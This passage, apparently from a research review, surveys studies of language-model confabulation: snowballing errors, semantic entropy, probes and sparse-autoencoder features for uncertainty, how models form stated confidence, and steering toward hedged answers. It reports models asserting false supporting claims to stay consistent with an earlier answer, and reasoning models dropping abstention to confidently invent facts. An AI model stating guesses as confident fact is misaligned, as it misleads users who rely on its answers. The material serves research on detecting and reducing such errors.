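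The two conversations differed by a single token, "Yes" or "No". Subtracting the residual stream at "No" from that at "Yes" gave a direction that was similar across many topics. When Armstrong removed this shared direction over a range of layers, at most 17% of the coupling remained in any model. Removing a random direction left at least 75% in the assistant models. An earlier answer therefore leaves a specific trace that later answers depend on. But many of the questions were matters of opinion or classification, where some consistency between answers is reasonable, so the experiment doesn't show how often this trace leads to false statements.

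### Errors that build on earlier errors

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave this problem its usual name, "snowballing", in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, all too complex for a model to solve before generating its first word. ChatGPT and GPT-4 still began with "Yes" or "No" at least 95% of the time, then generated a justification for that answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 answered no.

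ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false supporting claims in this way, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The researchers concluded that the models had made these claims to stay consistent with their opening word, not because they lacked the knowledge to reject them. The rates may be somewhat inflated, because the correct reply was normally "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would seem to recognise its errors. Asking the models to reason before answering removed all errors on the senator questions and most errors on the others, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still contained false claims of this kind.

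Sadi and colleagues tested whether the same explanation holds for obscure facts. They collected 111 answers from three recent assistants in which a wrong fact led to further claims, then replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue from there. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing the original error with a different wrong fact lowered the share by about as much, and when the researchers asked the questions separately, the models answered only 2 of the 111 correctly.

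The models were therefore not withholding a correct answer, and the truth of the inserted fact made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that any replacement may break the chain of claims that the original error supported. Part of the improvement may also come from how they chose the answers. Every answer already had further claims built on its error, so a new attempt would probably contain fewer errors even if the inserted fact had no effect.

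Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tracked errors through long replies. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 50% of claims that followed an unsupported one, a ratio of 1.71. In the smallest model, the ratio was only 1.08. The ratio stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti looked only at replies containing both kinds of claim, which partly rules out harder topics as the explanation.

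Larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, although the paper's title suggests they are less reliable. On one set of prompts, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% in the largest. However, the tendency for accuracy to decline over the course of a reply grew with model size.

Chakrabarti also found that a model's uncertainty about the next token rises when a false claim begins, then falls by half within one token. Once the invented name or date is in the text, the words after it are easy to predict. The model's disagreement with a stronger model takes three to five tokens to fall by half. Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series, so a detector that relies on the model's uncertainty works less well on the later claims.

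### Does longer reasoning correct an early error?

A model may detect a mistake when it writes out its reasoning. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with assigned numbers and asked them to keep a running total over many turns, which requires no outside knowledge. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. As that share rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even in very large models. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected, apparently because they worked out each total without referring back to their earlier answers.

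This remedy doesn't work everywhere. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that including failed attempts in the prompt lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors tended to be similar in structure to the old ones, and a model could be misled by an earlier attempt even after successfully checking it.

Models can also stick to errors they made in their own reasoning. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined reasoning models' failures on interactive visual puzzles. In 89.4% of the attempts, the model questioned its mistaken belief at least once, but it gave it up in only 7.5%. These figures exaggerate the problem if they exclude attempts in which the model corrected itself and then succeeded.

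Models recovered from errors more often in other experiments. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted an error in reasoning that had led to a correct answer. The model still reached the right answer without mentioning the error 45% of the time, explicitly corrected it 27% of the time, and carried it through to a wrong answer 28% of the time. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that planted errors did much more damage to most models, though DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, recovered well.

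These models had some means of finding the right answer, such as redoing a calculation, but a model that never learned someone's birthplace can't work it out by thinking for longer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions and found that most did not become consistently more accurate when given more time. Several made more errors because they stopped abstaining. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, 95% of its new wrong answers were to questions it had previously declined.

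In one case, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honour in 2005. It then invented supporting details and wrote that it was "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. On average, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through short reasoning, but only 17% of the way through long reasoning. Much of the extra text therefore came after the wrong answer had appeared.

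### A clinical typology applied to a reasoning model

*The Character of Confabulation*, a 2026 paper, describes this change with categories from medicine, drawing on Kopelman's 1987 study of patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder, and Alzheimer's disease. The categories are spontaneous confabulations, which are confident, elaborate and internally coherent, and provoked confabulations, which are shorter wrong answers to direct questions.

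The researchers turned the clinical features into three measurements:

- **Confidence of delivery:** how uncertain the model is about each token as it writes.
- **Elaboration:** how much the model adds around its answer.
- **Failed self-monitoring:** the gap between the confidence a model reports and its actual confidence.

They used these to sort 200 replies by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to TriviaQA questions into six categories. The automatic labels agreed fairly well with 50 labels assigned by hand, with a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

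With reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and answered 3% correctly. With reasoning on, it attempted every question and answered 17% correctly, but confabulated on 66%. The researchers classed 29% of all replies as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. Accuracy alone would show only a 14-percentage-point improvement, not the change from mostly refusing to mostly confabulating.

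Every reply answered a direct question, so in the usual medical sense all of these confabulations were provoked, and "spontaneous" here describes their style. The measures of confidence and elaboration may overlap. Chakrabarti's results suggest that the extra text after an invention is easy for a model to predict, so a long false answer could score as confident simply because it is long. The study covers only one very small model, and the proportions may be quite different in larger ones.

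Other researchers classify these errors differently. Vannacci (2026), in *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter to a medical journal, proposes separating ordinary from delusional confabulation in clinical settings. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves "confabulation" for errors that persist however the model generates its answer, and uses "semantic illusion" for errors a model makes despite having the relevant information. Its definition of confabulation is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues', which requires the error to vary from one sample to the next.

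## Whether models represent their own uncertainty

A model may state a guess as fact for one of three reasons. It may contain no signal of uncertainty. It may contain a signal that looks like uncertainty but tracks something else, such as how hard the question sounds. Or it may represent its uncertainty without expressing it in the answer. There is good evidence that some signal exists, which counts against the first explanation. The other two each fit part of the evidence, and which fits better depends on what the model is supposed to be uncertain about.

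### Four kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about the next token is the easiest kind to measure. If the model gives token *i* a probability of *p<sub>i</sub>*, the token entropy is

*H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> ln p<sub>i</sub>*

The entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and two equally likely tokens give ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Token entropy can be high even when the model has an answer. If asked for the capital of France, a model might be equally likely to begin with "Paris" or "It's" and name Paris either way.

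Uncertainty about meaning is about what the whole answer says, however it is worded. Uncertainty about answerability is about the question, which may rest on a false premise or have no known answer. Uncertainty about correctness is about whether a particular answer is true.

How much a model's answers to a question vary in meaning does not always indicate whether they are correct. A model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same wrong answer every time. It may respond to a false premise just as consistently. It may also divide its probability between two cities and happen to output the right one.

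### Measuring uncertainty about meaning

To calculate semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and use another language model to judge which of them entail each other. Two answers share a meaning if each entails the other in the context of the question. The semantic entropy is then

*SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)*

where *P(c)* is the share of the probability that belongs to answers with meaning *c*. If a developer doesn't reveal the model's probabilities, the share of sampled answers with that meaning can stand in for *P(c)*, and the method works about as well. Suppose that ten answers fall into three meanings, with five, three and two answers each:

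*SE = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats*

The semantic entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all mean the same thing, to ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, when each has a different meaning. Ten answers with the same meaning score 0 even if they are all wrong.

The method averaged an AUROC of 0.79, well above the 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a separate answer. Asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.698, and a probe on the model's final internal state reached 0.687. The probe did even worse when trained on questions from a different dataset.

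For longer text, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and had GPT-4 answer them. Variation in its answers predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true.

The grouping step can go wrong. When a model dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the method counted these as two meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

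The researchers conclude that models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had suggested, but that they "don't know they know" it. The results show that the model's output distribution contains information about uncertainty, although an outside program has to extract it by collecting and comparing the answers. The spread of a die's results also reflects how unpredictable it is, even though the die doesn't represent that unpredictability. Evidence that a model represents its uncertainty has to come from its internal activity or from what it reports.

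Semantic entropy is still a common baseline. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, includes the count-based version and divides the entropy by its maximum, so the example above would score about 0.45. Chakrabarti applied the method to single claims in long replies by comparing each claim with 25 other replies to the same prompt and sorting those replies by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither.

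The main practical drawback of semantic entropy is the compute needed to sample many answers. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes successors that need less compute, including probes that estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity and linear probes for long text. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that a small disturbance to the model can change the probability of a whole answer a lot, which makes an entropy based on those probabilities unreliable. The version based on counts doesn't use the probabilities directly, but a disturbed model would also produce different samples.

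### Probes for correctness

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) introduced two measures that researchers still use. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is true. P(IK), short for "I know", is a fine-tuned model's estimate, before it answers, of the probability that it will be right. Large models were reasonably well calibrated on average, which was early evidence that they have some information about their own correctness.

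Later researchers looked for this information with probes. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, argued that earlier probes had often read the wrong token. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right, but many probes read the last token of the reply or of the question. The researchers had two Mistral and two Llama models answer questions freely from ten datasets, used another model to locate the exact answer in each reply, and trained probes at that position. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors made by the two chat versions.

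| Method | Mistral 7B, trivia | Mistral 7B, maths | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Lowest token score within the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

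The probe at the exact answer did best in every column, though its lead on Llama's trivia questions was small. Detection was fairly good just after the question, weakened as the reply went on, and peaked at the answer. So before the model writes anything, its activity contains some information about whether it is likely to succeed, and it contains more once the model has produced an answer.

These probes worked on a new dataset only if it required similar skills to the one they were trained on, such as recalling facts. When the skills differed, they did no better than measures based on the model's output scores. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models represent truth in several distinct ways rather than through one general signal. But each probe may instead have learned patterns specific to its dataset, which would also explain the poor transfer without requiring the model to represent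 anything about truth.

### Does the probe read the model or the question?

Kazei's text-only baselines showed that the question alone can reveal a lot about whether a model will answer it correctly. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a probe can predict many of its errors by recognising history questions. If a dataset includes yes-or-no questions, the probe can predict success on those, since even a guess is often right. Faulty answer keys can add another pattern for the probe to learn. For example, one dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so graders mark other true answers as errors.

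Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well Llama 3 8B's correctness can be predicted from the question alone. A separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters processed each question without any input from Llama, and a classifier used the encoder's output to predict whether Llama would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six datasets. Much of the performance of published probes that score around 0.80 may therefore come from information in the questions.

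The researchers then separated the topics, so that none of the topics used for testing had appeared in training.

| Dataset | Topics in training and test | Probe on Llama | Question only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel (short facts) | Shared | 0.888 | 0.826 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel | Separate | 0.703 | 0.576 | 0.128 |
| Explain (long answers) | Shared | 0.847 | 0.694 | 0.153 |
| Explain | Separate | 0.686 | 0.619 | 0.067 |

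With separate topics, both kinds of classifier did much worse. The probe still outperformed the question-only classifier, and its lead grew on the short facts but shrank on the long answers. So probes do pick up some information from inside the model, but much less than their original scores suggest.

The difference is only a rough estimate of what the model contributes. Seo and colleagues assume that information from the question and from the model adds up, although the two can overlap. Llama may also detect features of the question that the small encoder misses, and the difference would then include their effect as if it were self-knowledge.

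When topics change, a model's confidence can predict whether its answer is correct better than a probe can. When Llama was told to answer in one word, its first-token probabilities predicted correctness on ParaRel's separate topics with an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.595 without the instruction. The probe scored 0.703, even though it used 4,096 numbers from the model. The instruction probably helps because the first token of a short answer carries most of the answer's meaning.

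Seo and colleagues also object to reading a probe at the answer, which Orgad and colleagues did. The probe has access to both the question and the proposed answer, so it may detect whether the two fit together rather than the model's own assessment. That may not matter for a practical error detector, but it matters for the claim that the model knows it is wrong.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns more generally that probes and sparse autoencoders can give plausible results even on untrained networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. Researchers therefore need to compare a high score with a suitable baseline, such as the score from a random network or from a classifier given only the text.

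### Answerable questions and correct answers

A model can fail by answering an answerable question incorrectly or by answering an unanswerable one at all. Researchers often use a single score to decide when a model should abstain, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether the same signal detects both failures. Wagner gave five chat models, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, up to 300 questions each from the SelfAware dataset. Half were factual, and the rest had no definite answer. For each model, he trained one set of classifiers on the confidence of its output (the average log-probability of its answer and the entropy of the first token) and another on its internal activity at the end of the prompt. The table shows the range of AUROC across the models.

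| What the classifier reads | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

Output confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well but was poor at identifying unanswerable questions. In Gemma 2 2B, answers to unanswerable questions were about as confident as wrong answers to factual questions. The internal score for answerability instead grouped wrong answers with right ones and separated both from the unanswerable questions. This grouping persisted when Wagner excluded all the wrongly answered questions from the training data, so the choice of labels doesn't explain it.

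However, the near-perfect score for answerability is misleading. Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions are philosophical or personal, such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?", and a classifier given only the words of the questions reached 0.87. Seo and colleagues point out that such questions are unanswerable for every model, so a model needs no information about itself to recognise them.

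Wagner therefore ran a harder test with CREPE, a dataset of real questions from Reddit, some of which rest on a false premise. He used 500 of these and 500 without a false premise. Both kinds come from the same users and period, so their wording is less of a clue to which is which.

| Signal | AUROC for false premises |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on output confidence | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
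| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 0.69–0.73 |
| The same, trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |

The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. When Wagner asked Qwen2.5-7B directly whether questions were sound, it gave an average probability of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with false premises. Internal activity distinguished the two kinds of question better than any form of output did. The probe trained on SelfAware also worked moderately well on CREPE, which suggests that some of what it detects is common to both datasets.

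This is fairly good evidence that the model contains information it doesn't express, but the hidden signal is modest. The comparison with the question's words is also a weak test, because word counts ignore order and meaning. A sentence encoder like the one Seo and colleagues used would be a stronger control.

Output confidence can sometimes identify unanswerable questions. When Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B about invented countries, its output confidence separated them from real ones with an AUROC of 0.90. It fails mainly on unanswerable questions about real things, for which the model has plenty of related information. Wagner's results for correctness are less certain than those for answerability, because the models answered only 28–42% of the factual questions correctly, which left few right answers for testing.

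### Features for uncertainty and features for error

A model can also be confident and wrong, or uncertain and right. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these cases in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* to separate uncertainty from correctness inside Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The models answered four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The researchers measured uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities on the four options, which ranges from 0 to ln 4 (about 1.39 nats). They counted the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain, and set aside the rest.

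This gave a two-by-two grid of confident or uncertain answers that were right or wrong. The researchers compared uncertain right answers with confident right answers to find features linked to uncertainty, and confident wrong answers with confident right ones to find features linked to error. They used sparse autoencoders to list the features in every layer and kept those that were significantly more active in the uncertain or wrong group. Some features passed only one test, and the researchers call those that passed both "confounded".

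They then suppressed features by setting their activity to zero at the last token of the prompt, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. They tested up to five features of each type in each layer, first one at a time.

| Features linked to | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of suppression on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty only | 700 | 7,766 | Single features lowered it by up to 10.2 points in Llama and 8.7 in Gemma |
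| Error only | 255 | 3,778 | Average change of 0.03 points or less |
| Both | 102 | 934 | A selected group raised it by 1.1 points in Llama and 0.2 in Gemma |

Patel and colleagues describe the uncertainty features as essential to the model, the error features as inert and the confounded features as harmful. But only some of the uncertainty features are essential. In Llama, 63 of the 160 they tested could be removed without lowering accuracy. Removing all 63 at once hardly changed accuracy but lowered entropy by 0.38 nats, as one would expect if they contribute to uncertainty.

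The result for the error features is the most relevant to confabulation. These features were more active when the model was confidently wrong, but 68% of the 137 tested in Llama had almost no effect on accuracy when suppressed, and they were nearly useless for predicting errors. They may therefore be faint by-products of a mistake rather than a signal the model could use. Some may be false positives, because the researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests. When they split questions at the median entropy instead of comparing the top and bottom quarters, only 7.5% of Llama's error features kept their label, and most of the rest were relabeled as confounded.

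Among the confounded features, the researchers first selected those that lowered entropy without reducing accuracy when removed individually. They then removed them all at once and tested the model on new questions. In Llama, removing 55 of these features raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 nats. Random features selected by the same rule had almost no effect. The gains carried over to two other multiple-choice benchmarks. But entropy changed far more than accuracy. On a single question, an entropy of about 0.2 could mean that one option has 96% of the probability. A model this confident that gets 37% of questions wrong is badly overconfident, so "harmful" is a questionable label for features that had kept its confidence lower. When the researchers selected features only for reducing entropy, accuracy fell by almost 11 points.

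The same features were useful for deciding when to abstain. A classifier using just three of them from one layer of Llama predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.787. If Llama answered only when this classifier gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, it would answer 53% of the questions with 81% accuracy. When the researchers instead offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, Llama chose it on only 9% of questions and answered the rest with 64% accuracy.

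Llama therefore had information about its uncertainty that had little effect on whether it chose "I don't know". This information had reached its output probabilities, since the entropy of the four options predicted correctness slightly better than the three features did (0.805).

The multiple-choice format limits what this experiment can show about confabulation, because the model never has to invent an answer. A pure guess is also right one time in four, so some of the uncertain right answers must have been lucky. The uncertain and confident right answers therefore differ in how often the model knew the answer, as well as in how confident it was. Features that have no effect on choosing among four letters could still matter when a model writes a name or a date. The researchers acknowledge that their findings may depend on the task, the sparse autoencoders and the size of the models.

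### Neurons that adjust confidence

A model's confidence can change without any change in its preferred answer. Stolfo and colleagues (2024) identified neurons in the last MLP layer that change confidence in this way, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) explain in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* The neurons act through the normalisation step, in which the model rescales its vector to a standard size before calculating the logits. If a neuron adds to the vector in a direction that has almost no effect on any logit, the rescaling shrinks the rest of the vector. This brings the logits closer together and makes the probabilities more even.

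For example, if the top two logits are 4 apart, the first token is about 55 times as probable as the second. Halving every logit reduces the gap to 2, which makes the first token only about 7 times as probable. Token entropy rises, but the first token still ranks highest. The commit-abstain margin would likewise shrink but stay positive. Neurons of this kind can therefore lower a model's confidence and make its sampled answers more varied, without making it abstain when it always picks the most probable token.

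### How a model arrives at a stated confidence

Users can also ask a model how confident it is. The model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while processing the answer and retrieve the result later. To find out which, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with its own earlier answers and asked it to choose a confidence level, such as "almost certain".

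The experiments suggest that Gemma retrieves a confidence estimate it formed before the request for one. In the prompt, a line break separated the answer from the request for a confidence level. Activity at the line break can't depend on the request, because a model processes each position using only the text up to that point. Yet steering that activity towards high or low confidence changed the level that Gemma stated. The effect was strongest in layers 21–25, while steering at the position just before the stated level worked best in layers 30–35. Copying the line-break activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one also lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.

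Blocking attention showed the route more directly. With a shorter prompt, blocking attention from the final position to the line break changed the stated number in about 21% of cases, while blocking it to the question and answer changed the number in only about 10%, no more than in a control. Confidence therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the report, much as a recalled attribute passes from a name to the end of a prompt.

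The model's stated confidence also reflected more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activity at the line break accounted for 38%. The researchers infer that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Stated confidence wasn't especially good at separating right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the answer's average log-probability.

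This evaluation may fail to prevent confabulation partly because it comes too late. Changing the model's activity just before the answer had no effect on its stated confidence, so the evaluation forms after the model has answered, when it would have to retract the answer rather than withhold it.

In smaller models, stated confidence may contain almost no information about whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Probes on the same questions reach an AUROC of 0.6–0.8, so the models contain information about their correctness that is missing from the confidence they report.

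### Does confidence influence abstention?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). They turned SimpleQA's factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and measured each model's confidence in its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining.

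GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones much better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (a pseudo R² of 0.106). GPT-4o got 69% of the questions it answered right, only slightly above the 64% it had reached on all of them. Its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, which would have allowed a much better selection of questions to answer.

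To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B by changing its internal activity. The strongest push towards low confidence made it abstain on 66.5% of questions, and the strongest push towards high confidence reduced this to 7%. Each push was at most 6% of the length of the vector it changed, so these results are less likely than those of many steering experiments to come from putting the model in an unnatural state. But the steering direction came from comparing questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to abstaining with questions on which it preferred answering only slightly, so it may represent a preference for answering as well as confidence in the answer.

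Gemma's confidence was also a poor indicator of whether its answers were correct. Its activity just before the answer accounted for 58% of the variation in confidence based on output probabilities, but a probe on that activity predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. After the researchers controlled for confidence, the part of that activity that tracked correctness did not help predict abstention. The signal in Gemma therefore did reach the output, but it contained little information about whether the answer was right.

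The two models failed in different ways, so no single explanation of missing uncertainty covers both. The prompt encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Even so, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

### Self-knowledge or a shared sense of difficulty

Researchers usually can't inspect the internal activity of the leading commercial models, but they can compare the models' self-reports with their performance. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks in fact recall, law, maths and science. The models replied yes or no before trying to answer the questions.

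The models largely agreed about which factual questions were hard. They differed mainly in how readily they said yes, as if they were using one scale of difficulty with different cut-offs. This scale matched actual performance mostly on questions that every model got right or every model got wrong.

The more demanding test compared models in pairs. If models know their own abilities, one that says it can answer a question should do better on it than one that says it can't. There was almost no such relationship after adjusting for differences in overall accuracy. Claude's confidence predicted Gemini's performance as accurately as Claude's own. Maths seemed to be an exception, but the reasoning models had tried to solve those problems before saying whether they could.

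This supports the view that reported confidence tracks an estimate of question difficulty that language models generally share. It also explains how a model can seem well calibrated with little information about itself. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports that accuracy generally rises with a model's stated confidence. A shared estimate of difficulty would be enough to produce that pattern. The models in that study did not consistently reason for longer when their confidence was low. Anthropic's models often wrote less when their confidence was high, while several open models wrote more.

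The study by Moran and Whiting has limits. A yes-or-no reply discards most of the detail in a model's confidence, and the models gave only one reply to each question. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that used surface features of the models' written reasoning predicted success better than their yes-or-no replies. The models also had to state their confidence before answering, whereas the Gemma experiments suggest that much of the assessment happens after the answer.

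*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested more directly whether models can report their internal states. A prompt contradicted something the model had learned, such as the capital of France. After seeing labelled examples, the model was asked to report how strongly its layers represented each of the two answers. Both models did this with some success, and each predicted its own internal state better than it predicted the other's.

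In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a test of introspection must be impossible to pass from the input alone. They trained simple classifiers on the input vectors for only two of the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome". In Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the models had. The models may therefore have relied on familiar word patterns. But this doesn't easily explain why each model predicted itself better than the other, since both read the same text.

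Singh and colleagues also re-examined Anthropic's test of whether a model detects a concept injected into its activity. They added a condition in which nothing was injected and the prompt alone pushed the model towards the concept. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when told to distinguish the two cases. The models seemed to detect that something was unusual rather than that someone had changed their activity. The researchers could not test the Claude models from the original experiment, which might do better.

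They also set a stricter condition, that a model must represent its own state as a state, for instance by representing that an answer was a guess. Nobody has convincingly shown that a model does this. The condition matters more for claims about self-knowledge than for preventing confabulation, because a model could in principle abstain reliably by responding to the internal effects of weak recall without representing them as its own.

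## Getting models to act on their uncertainty

A signal of uncertainty prevents a false answer only if something acts on it. Developers can change a model's internal activity as it writes, train it to abstain or to report its confidence honestly, or use a separate program to filter the answers users see. All of these approaches can reduce false answers, but they also withhold some right ones.

It is hard to compare how well models choose which questions to decline, because a model can make fewer errors just by answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing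 what to decline. The second model might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about. A fair comparison therefore uses the same answer rate (the share of questions answered) for both models.

### Adding doubt to the wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for a direction that controls how much doubt a model expresses. They call this doubt verbal uncertainty and define it from a listener's point of view:

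*verbal uncertainty = 1 − the probability a listener would give the claim after reading the answer*

"Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has more verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, a larger language model served as the listener and scored several sampled answers to each question.

The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B factual questions and selected the questions that got the most and least doubtful answers. They averaged the residual stream at the last token of the question for each group, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Adding this direction made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them more assertive. Directions from three datasets were similar in the middle and later layers.

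Ji and colleagues then compared the doubt a model expressed with its semantic entropy, their measure of its actual uncertainty. For Llama, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open (questions from web searches) and 0.05 on PopQA. Part of the mismatch comes from using semantic entropy as the measure. If a model replies "I don't know" every time, it expresses great doubt, but its semantic entropy is zero because every reply means the same thing. Llama declined 43% of the PopQA questions, which probably explains much of the low correlation there. The mismatch that matters for confabulation is the opposite one, in which a model's answers vary in meaning but each one sounds certain.

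To close that gap, the researchers steered the model as follows:

1. They sampled several answers, then measured their semantic entropy and their verbal uncertainty on a common scale from 0 to 1.
2. A simple classifier used both numbers to flag questions that were likely to produce a false answer.
3. For flagged questions, they set the strength of the push to the semantic uncertainty minus the verbal uncertainty, with a minimum of zero and a fixed maximum.
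4. They added the direction at that strength to every token as the model wrote its answer.

The table shows averages over the three datasets, before and after steering. Before steering, almost every wrong answer sounded confident.

| Model | Wrong and confident | Wrong in total | Right | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
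| Mistral 7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Llama 3.1 8B gave about three fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost. The ratio was about six to one for both Mistral and Qwen, but only about two to one for the larger Llama model. Some of the remaining wrong answers now came with a hedge that warned the reader.

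A control experiment with random directions weakens one of these results. On TriviaQA, random pushes of the same size reduced Llama 3.1 8B's confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, almost as much as the uncertainty direction did (to 19.0%). On NQ-Open, the uncertainty direction was clearly better, reducing them from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random pushes reduced them to 35.2%.

The method also needs several samples for every question. Replacing the sampling with probes on the question cut the benefit on PopQA by about two-thirds. Because the strength of the push depends on semantic entropy, the method adds little or no doubt to a false answer that the model repeats consistently.

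### Training a model to decline

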